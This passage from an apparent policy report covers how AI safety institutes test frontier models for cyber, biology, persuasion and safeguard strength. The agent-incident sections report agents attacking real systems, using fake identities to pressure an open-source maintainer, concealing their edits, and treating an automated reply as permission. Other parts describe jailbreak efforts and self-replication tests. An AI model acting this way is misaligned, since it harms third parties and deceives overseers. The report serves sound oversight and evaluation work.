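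Mythos Preview could not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the computers that control industrial equipment. AISI also cautioned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems.

### Results since April 2026

In May, AISI reported on a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones three times. AISI pointed out that a later version of a model can change the estimate of what the best systems can do, even without a new product. This complicates testing for governments that organise it around launches.

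*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that four publicly released closed models had completed the attack by July, the best of them in seven of ten runs. The table gives the published results for individual models, with a dash where AISI gave only the number of completed runs. The last two models are Chinese and open-weight.

| Model | Date of report | Runs completed | Average steps out of 32 |
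|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | None | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

AISI had expected to need harder tests, writing in April that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the strongest models. Its Zero Energy range, which two OpenAI models completed at the first attempt, has no planted attack route. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its security design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network has separate corporate, management and research areas, and its protections include encrypted internal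 traffic and software that monitors individual machines for attacks. The models began without login details and had to gain administrative control of the research area.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs out of 12 and GPT-6 Astra 11 out of 11, with a twelfth cut short by an unrelated fault. The run that made the news took just over five hours, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models also formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its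 earlier ranges.

An error in setting up the test network let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to work their way towards. AISI also had to turn off one set of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, Help Net Security reported. These problems weaken any claim about how the models would do against a network secured as the designers intended. The comparison between models is more reliable, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed. AISI plans to correct the error and to test models starting from both outside and inside the network.

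### The Frontier AI Trends Report and what has overtaken it

Individual tests like these are hard to interpret without a longer record. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* was AISI's first public attempt to provide one. It brings together two years of tests on more than 30 models released between 2022 and October 2025. It does not name models or companies, because AISI wanted to show the general direction rather than rank products. Testers normally repeated each task ten times per model.

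In cybersecurity tests, the best models completed half of the apprentice-level tasks, which suit someone with one to three years' experience, up from below 9% in late 2023. In 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level task. Models also became able to complete longer tasks. In early 2023, the tasks they could complete with a 50% success rate would take a human expert under ten minutes. By mid-2025, that length had grown to over an hour, and AISI estimated that it was doubling roughly every eight months.

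In chemistry and biology, AISI compared models with experts who had doctorates or equivalent experience. It wrote more than 280 open-ended questions for each subject, on topics such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. The experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best models did about 60% better than the experts in biology, scoring roughly 61%. On questions about why an experiment had gone wrong, the most advanced systems did almost 90% better than the experts. By mid-2025, models had also overtaken experts on troubleshooting questions that included photographs, such as a picture of bacteria in a dish.

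As well as asking models questions, AISI asked them to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. Another language model graded each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below five meant that the protocol lacked something essential. Models began to produce workable protocols in late 2024, and researchers tried a selection in a real laboratory and confirmed that they could work. Models could find the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but they still struggled to complete the design.

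AISI tested autonomy with software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. Models completed fewer than 5% of them in late 2023 and over 40% by mid-2025. AISI also tested models on simplified versions of the steps they would need to copy themselves to other computers. The success rate on 11 such tasks rose from under 5% for the best model of early 2023 to over 60% for two models in summer 2025. The models were better at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at installing a copy and keeping it running.

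The cyber findings became outdated fastest. In December 2025, AISI wrote that models still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks. Four months later, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones and solved 73% of the expert-level capture-the-flag tasks.

The eight-month doubling time went out of date even sooner. In February 2026 AISI put it at 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. At that rate, the length of task a model can complete would grow almost sixfold in a year, compared with nearly threefold at the old rate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, though in May AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

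The new estimate uses a stricter measure, the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes. It would therefore complete four out of five tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite and the model can use 2.5 million tokens on each.

AISI keeps the token limit low so that it can compare old and new models, but the limit understates what the new ones can do. Without it, the latest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI cannot tell from this suite at what task length the model would begin to fail.

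Six long tasks are a thin basis for a trend, and AISI has timed only a few people on them. But the 4.7-month estimate does not depend on any single model, since it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out one model at a time. Outside researchers have found similar rates. Results from METR, a non-profit evaluator, imply that the length of software tasks that models can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research worked with ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months for offensive cyber tasks since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The groups used different tasks, so their estimates were unlikely to match exactly, but all were well under eight months.

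Given METR's trend, the report's figure for hour-long software tasks is almost certainly out of date too. It is harder to tell whether the chemistry and biology figures are. AISI published two posts on biology in October 2026, but they covered whether coding agents can rebuild specialised biological software and whether removing hazardous material from training data works as a safeguard. No post on its blog up to late October repeats the comparison with experts. The public therefore has recent information on what models can do in cyberattacks, but its information on biology, where a mistake could kill more people, is at least a year old.

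### How far open-weight models lag behind

The *Trends Report* put open models four to eight months behind closed ones, based on other organisations' general tests. In July 2026, AISI replaced that figure for cyber capabilities with its own estimate of four to seven months. To measure the gap, AISI looks for an earlier closed model with about the same score as the open one and counts the months between their release dates.

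On the narrow cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. On the ranges it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. These gaps of four and seven months are the two ends of the estimate. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older on the narrow tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best cyber models when it came out. DeepSeek's model was therefore more than seven months behind on long attacks. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks a particular hacking skill or has trouble sticking to a long plan.

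Price may matter as much as the lag. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on a cyber range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Claude run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although repeated attempts do not necessarily lead to a success. The open models' safeguards did little to hinder the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times.

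Officials should be careful about using the lag as a forecast. AISI says it does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If they do, after the same lag, the abilities AISI saw in April would become freely available between August and November 2026.

### The American evaluations of Chinese models

The US centre, CAISI, regularly publishes evaluations of Chinese models. It evaluated DeepSeek V3.1 in 2025 and then Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released on 6 November that year. The second evaluation covered cyber, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but was behind the leading American ones. In all four areas, particularly cyber and mathematics, it was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

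The fullest published numbers are for Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3. CAISI and AISI tested it together and published a preliminary assessment on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release. One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards turning each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, which is running code of the attacker's choice. The most cyber-capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

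On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out five months before Kimi K3, reached step 16, so Kimi K3's lag is consistent with what AISI had measured for other open models.

CAISI also combines results from several benchmarks into one scale of cyber ability, similar to a chess rating. A 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model rated 400 points higher would succeed about ten times out of eleven. Kimi K3's position on this scale is less certain than the other models' because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

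Critics can object that these evaluations also serve American trade policy. The centre's mandate includes assessing rival countries' AI, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promoted the Kimi K3 assessment as evidence that the United States still leads. The assessment's presentation gives the critics some support, because the opening summary focuses on how far Kimi K3 is behind the American models, while its completion of an entire network attack appears only in the detailed results. That single success is probably the more important finding for a company that might be attacked.

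UK AISI and CAISI publish their methods, including the number of tasks and attempts, the token limit and the margins of error, and describe the results as preliminary. Outsiders can run ExploitBench on Kimi K3 and check the score. UK AISI has no obvious interest in promoting American products, and its own tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro also found a lag. The numbers are therefore fairly credible. But some of the benchmarks are private, so outsiders cannot repeat every test, and the published methods do not explain why CAISI chose these models or emphasised the ranking.

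The testers also switched off the American models' outer safeguards for the comparison. This suits a measure of ability, but the ranking does not show which model would be most useful to a criminal. The public uses the American models with those safeguards on, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Someone who cannot get round the American safeguards might get more help from Kimi K3, even though it is the weaker model.

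### What a capability result supports

A successful run shows that a particular model could do a particular task with the tools, budget and starting position it had. The result is a lower bound on the model's ability, as AISI said of the Zero Energy results, because a better scaffold, more computing time or a human helper might have taken it further. Testers also need to check how the model reached its result, because AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

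A model's failure on a test supports much weaker conclusions than a success. Mythos Preview could not finish the Cooling Tower test in April, but a later version did in May. A government that took the April result as proof that industrial systems were safe from the model would have been wrong within weeks.

The usefulness of a lower bound also depends on the test conditions, which can be easier in a simulation than in reality. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the Zero Energy results were neither proof that AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation nor evidence that it could evade a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The test may therefore have been harder than attacking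 an organisation with old software and nobody watching for intruders.

Adding human defenders would make the tests more realistic. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is now necessary because models have become too capable for simpler settings. But tests with human defenders would be much more expensive and complicated to build, and the results would depend on the defenders' skill, so a model could look weaker on one range than on another only because it had faced a better team.

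Even a perfectly realistic test would not predict how much harm a model will do. That depends on who can get access to the model, whether its safeguards hold, how many people want to use it for an attack and how quickly their targets respond. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 performs about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a good reason not to treat a test score as a forecast of harm, but only a weak reason to doubt the score itself, because safeguards can keep most customers from using an ability the model has, and attackers may need time to learn how to exploit it.

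Some decisions do not need a forecast of harm. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to deal with weaknesses in their systems within hours, not days, and to take old systems offline if they cannot maintain them properly. The result was a reason to follow this advice sooner, though Haigh acknowledged that none of it was new.

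## How safeguards and agents are tested

A capability test measures what a model can do when testers do all they can to help it succeed. A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get dangerous help from a model whose developer has tried to prevent this. A good result on one test is weak evidence of a good result on the other, because a very capable model may be well protected, while anyone may be able to get dangerous information from a weaker one with a trick from a public forum.

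### The parts of a safeguard test

Testers first need a specific claim to check. "Our model is safe" is too vague, but they could check the claim that a biology graduate with no experience of attacking AI systems cannot get usable help with a dangerous pathogen from the product on sale.

The claim implies a particular kind of attacker, which matters because the testers are usually far more skilled than that attacker. If a specialist needs a day to get past the safeguards, a beginner may never manage it, but a hostile state probably will.

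Testers next set the attacker's resources, including how much time and what kind of access the attacker has, and whether the attacker may use attacks that others have published. Some developers also look for malicious users and ban them. If the testers' accounts cannot be suspended, the test does not measure that protection.

Finally, the testers choose an outcome to measure. They can measure the share of harmful requests that the model answers, which is easy to compare between models but depends heavily on the list of requests, since almost any model will refuse the crudest ones. They can also measure the number of hours an expert needs to break the safeguards. This is closer to what a government wants to know, but it reflects the effort of finding an attack, and using one that somebody else has found can take much less. AISI usually combines the two by measuring how long experts take to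 find a "universal jailbreak", an attack that gets a model to answer a wide range of harmful requests.

Expert hours may also become a less informative measure as attackers automate their work. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### How much effort the safeguards cost an attacker

AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by December 2025, when it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The answers AISI extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. But the effort required varied widely. AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second system's took more than seven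 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. AISI expected that a novice would need far longer.

The comparison shows that better safeguards are possible, but not that safeguards in general improved 40-fold in six months, because it covers only two systems and biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended subjects. AISI often found it much easier to get harmful answers from the same model on other subjects. Even within a single subject, some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. Some very recent systems failed against basic, widely available attacks, while others withstood many hours of attempts.

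AISI attributed most of the variation between systems to how much work each company had put into its defences. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack, so a government can't assume that the next model will be safer because it is more capable. In data from a public competition run with the security company Gray Swan AI, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

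Open-weight models are the hardest to protect. Users can easily remove a model's refusals, and the developer cannot fix copies that have already been downloaded. One alternative is to keep hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 AISI reported that this was effective in open-weight protein models and largely preserved their other abilities, but that further training by a user might undo it.

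AISI acknowledged that its measure of whether a model answers forbidden questions does not capture whether the answers are correct or whether a novice could use them. An answer therefore does not necessarily help anyone. Safeguards can still be useful even though every system has a jailbreak. AISI argues that strong protection on the most capable models can delay easy, widespread misuse and give defenders time to prepare. That argument depends on the delay being long enough to be useful, and the number of hours experts need to find a jailbreak is not enough to establish this.

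### Agents that act outside their instructions

In a safeguard test, the assumed threat is a person with bad intentions. But in July 2026, agents that AISI was testing did harmful things that nobody had asked them to do.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. The other five models took none.

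In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. It proposed a change to a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. UK AISI found no real-world harm but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on human vigilance.

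The two GPT-5.6 Sol actions were milder. According to OpenAI, AISI counted them as unsanctioned because the task did not require them and they involved real accounts and services outside the test network. One was a failed attempt to make part of the test environment reachable from the internet.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with hacking. It had not told the agents to stay away from outside targets. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. That mistake cannot fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

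These numbers are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs contained an unsanctioned action, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts. AISI also couldn't establish how far the agents understood that their targets were real. This was "uncertain" even for the attack on the open-source project, according to the technical report (quoted in Willison, 2026).

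AISI's case is difficult to explain as a publicity stunt, because AISI sells no models and was reporting its own failure. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, noted that some commentators had wondered whether that summer's incidents were stunts to show off the developers' new tools.

AISI ran its next test in a simulation, using GPT-6 Astra before the model's release, and published the results on 28 September. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of its runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

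GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it had reasoned that the reply was probably automated. A real operator might have refused, so the result also points to a risk for companies that leave agents running overnight with nobody to answer their questions.

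Several conditions limit what can be concluded from the 29.2% figure. The cyber classifiers were off, and OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reported that the testers had given the model a summary of earlier failed attempts before it proposed the attack. The test therefore started at a point where an agent may be most likely to break the rules, and the same model would probably break them less often on an ordinary task. The figure also counts completed attacks, so a model can score higher by being more willing to attack or more skilled at it. AISI's main reservation was that the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation.

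OpenAI reached a more favourable conclusion from its own tests. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that the model is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be correct, because a model can break fewer rules on average and still be worse in one dangerous situation. The dangerous situation matters more to an official deciding whether to let the model run unsupervised on a company's network.

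AISI said its method, which draws on past incidents, could be scaled up to find related failures. The method cannot find kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown, and AISI called that an urgent and open technical question.

### When the test itself causes harm

Organisations that test hacking agents now have to worry about the agents escaping the test environment. The agents need enough freedom for the test to be realistic, and the developer has often removed the filters that would protect outsiders.

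In Anthropic's incident, a third-party testing environment that should have been isolated was connected to the internet, and Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, Help Net Security reported. The models had been told that they were in an offline simulation, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. An agent that has been told its targets are imaginary has little reason to avoid attacking them. The model's good behaviour therefore doesn't protect against this kind of error, and somebody has to check that the environment is isolated.

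In UK AISI's case, the internet connection was deliberate, because human attackers have internet access and the agents needed it to download tools. UK AISI admitted that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but the test itself had no real-time monitoring. Security staff noticed the activity through general security monitoring and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert on 28 July.

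An AI agent can learn about its testers even from inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software safely. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Since July, AISI has been adding tighter network controls to its cyber ranges, along with monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Its staff must now justify internet access for each test and check that the agent can solve the task by the intended route. The later Zero Energy tests ran with the internet off, according to Mathur. Agents on the live internet can harm real people. Simulations prevent this but can make the results less informative, because agents may notice that nothing is real and behave differently.

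### The October 2026 incident practices

On 16 October 2026, three American agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices, in five phases, for preventing and handling such incidents. The NSA is the country's signals intelligence agency, and CISA protects civilian networks and infrastructure. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes used in model tests. Members of a NIST consortium commented on it before publication.

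The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, including implicit ones. AISI's July incident seems to fit, even though nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that the computer system is the source of a control incident, rather than the target as in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The definition also covers agents that make unauthorised payments or move machinery. It excludes cases where an outsider has tricked or sabotaged the agent, because the agencies count such an agent as instructed.

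Operators should give an agent access only to what its task requires. They should restrict its network connections to an approved list and route them through a monitored gateway. Such a list would have made most of the July actions much harder. Operators should also expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the setup. Independent auditors should assess the controls, and a training run or test should start only if senior leaders accept the risk.

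Detection means monitoring the model, the software around it, the machine and the network, and keeping the records where the agent cannot alter them. Operators can also plant "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches something outside its limits. They should test their own monitors by attacking them, since an agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor reading it.

In the response phase, operators should stop the agent automatically, pause similar ones and cancel any passwords or keys it obtained. They should also preserve the model's weights, its reasoning and the actions that the controls rejected as evidence. Humans should verify the key facts, and any AI model that helps them should come from a different family, because a model from the same family might share the fault.

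To recover, the operator first rebuilds the system from versions it knows to be clean. Before restarting, the operator should confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. Incidents during training need extra care because a clumsy correction could reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect.

The agencies advise operators to warn everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those whose systems it used only to reach others. Operators should meet any legal duty to report, then voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA about control incidents and near-misses. The agencies also recommend public disclosure as early as feasible, where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

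Japan AISI has published an approach to incidents that assumes they are inevitable. The institute wants evaluators to check whether people can see why a system acted and contain it when it misbehaves. It warns that an organisation that can't tell how far a problem has spread may shut down far more than it needs to.

### What voluntary status leaves unsolved

Careful companies probably did much of this already, and others can ignore it. A company's leaders still make the central decision, whether a run is safe enough to start, and they don't have to tell anyone outside the company what level of risk they accepted or why.

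The advice also leaves the timing of disclosure largely to the company. TechRadar reported that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents breached a government health statistics portal. An Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to the police in Philadelphia, and the company did not detect this for 72 days. Better monitoring might have helped Anthropic detect the tip sooner, but guidance without a deadline may do little to prevent delays like OpenAI's.

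The same article criticises the document for leaving victims out of its audience. This is only partly fair, because one of the ten practices is about notifying victims. But victims cannot make a company follow that practice, and the guidance gives them little help in defending themselves.

Governments also lack a reliable count of AI incidents. A TechRadar article found about 30 disclosed by four developers between July and October, while its author's tally was over 80. He works for a security vendor, so he has an interest in a large number, and his count is hard to check. Participants at a NIST workshop in May called for common formats for reporting incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also said investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident, because an AI system can act differently under similar conditions. NIST plans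 to revise its main guidance on incident response and to study what information organisations should share, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

Companies could still have a reason to follow voluntary advice. According to National Law Review, the practices are likely to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, and the new definitions are likely to appear in contracts, insurance forms and lawsuits. However, a court usually considers whether a company acted reasonably only after someone has been harmed. A bill in the US Senate would go further by requiring security incidents to be reported within 72 hours, but it would apply only to large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon, according to The Vanguard USA.

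## Studies of people using AI and of systems after release

Capability and safeguard tests measure what a model produces, but the effect of that output depends on the people who read it. For example, a novice may not notice that a laboratory protocol lacks a step, and a voter may close the chat after one message. Tests without human participants cannot show how often such things happen.

In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute made this one of its main objections to AISI's approach. It argued that testers cannot judge safety by examining a model on its own. A drug regulator knows roughly who will take a medicine and why, so it can weigh benefits against harms. A general-purpose model may end up in thousands of products, and a test of GPT-4 reveals very little about the safety of an app built on it. The institute wanted AISI to work with sector regulators and to study tools the government was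 piloting, including their effects on the staff who used them. Its longer report on evaluations, *Under the radar?* (2024), also called for tests designed around the needs of specific regulators, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*.

All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* points out that AISI does not present its evaluations as safety certificates. That position is consistent with the criticism, but it leaves open who should test the products. The criticism is strongest where harm depends on the setting, as with bad medical advice, and weaker for autonomous hacking, since the models that broke into AISI's Zero Energy network needed no human help.

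Researchers study people's use of AI through experiments, surveys and monitoring. Experiments can show what effects AI has because they randomly assign who gets access to it. Surveys can measure how common a behaviour is. For example, AISI found that over a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, but this figure does not show whether it helped them. Monitoring tracks systems after release and depends on records that companies mostly hold.

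### Persuasion experiments

AISI's most detailed published work with human participants is on political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. *Science* published the work in December 2025, but the figures here come from the July preprint. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with one of 19 models, and then rated it again. The researchers had told the model to argue for the statement. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. An effect of ten points means that average agreement was ten points higher on the scale, not that one person in ten changed sides.

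Giving the models personal information about each individual added less than half a point on average, although many people had feared that AI would persuade by tailoring its arguments. Offering facts and evidence was the best of eight strategies. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, but training after the main training run could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

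The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose each reply. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about six points to nine, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Someone who wants a persuasive chatbot may therefore not need a frontier model or a way around its developer's safeguards.

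The most persuasive models also made more mistakes. When the newer GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims, because telling another model to invent information did not make it significantly more persuasive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, which the earlier experiments had not done. It reports four further experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The AISI and Oxford preprint first appeared in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. In the first three experiments, the topics were UK policies and the control group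 chatted with an AI about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

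The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The AI's lead, measured within each experiment, fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 afterwards, but the debaters' own improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

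Limiting the AI to roughly human message length and speed had a much clearer effect: its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under these limits, it also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from the amount of information it can supply. Participants were poor at spotting false information, so a more persuasive AI may not leave people better informed.

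The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. The canvassers had to type, however, and might do better in person.

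Hackenburg and colleagues have released the data and code behind these results, so outsiders can recheck the statistics. Under AISI's policy, however, the team can share only 24 example transcripts, so outsiders cannot read most of the arguments that persuaded people. The conversations often contain personal details, and someone could use them to train a more persuasive model.

### What the persuasion results mean for elections

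Neither study measured votes. Agreement with a policy is only one influence on a vote, and many people support a party whose policies they partly dislike.

The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers had 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rate the issues again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not detectably different from zero. The AI's remaining effect suggests that participants had not just been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A campaign could avoid some of this decay by holding its conversations in the last days before a vote, or by repeating them, which the experiments did not test.

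Reaching voters may be the larger obstacle. The political conversations in the 2026 study lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the participants were paid volunteers. Few people are likely to talk to a campaign's chatbot for that long without being paid, and those who would may already care about politics. If both sides use similar systems, their effects may also partly cancel out. The experiments are good evidence that AI can change opinions in a long text conversation, but they can't measure how many votes it would change in a real campaign.

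### How a biology uplift trial works

Officials can use randomised trials to judge how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon, an effect called uplift. Researchers assign novices at random to work on a task with or without AI, then count how many in each group complete it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it between June and August 2025. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body formed by AI developers, and Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity. Both had a representative on the advisory board and advised on the design but had no authority over it. Developers have an interest in a reassuring result, so it helps that the researchers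 registered their main outcome before the trial began and that the staff judging the samples did not know which group each came from.

The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block some questions.

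Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had no protocol and had to work out which materials to use from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They had to learn to measure small volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a virus and measure RNA. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy, but the skills resemble those needed to build a dangerous virus from its genetic sequence.

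The main outcome was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

### Why the null result does not settle the question

Only nine people completed the core tasks, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead of the group without AI. The 95% confidence interval for AI's effect on the completion rate runs from a reduction of about three-quarters to a 2.6-fold increase. The researchers had planned for success rates of roughly 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

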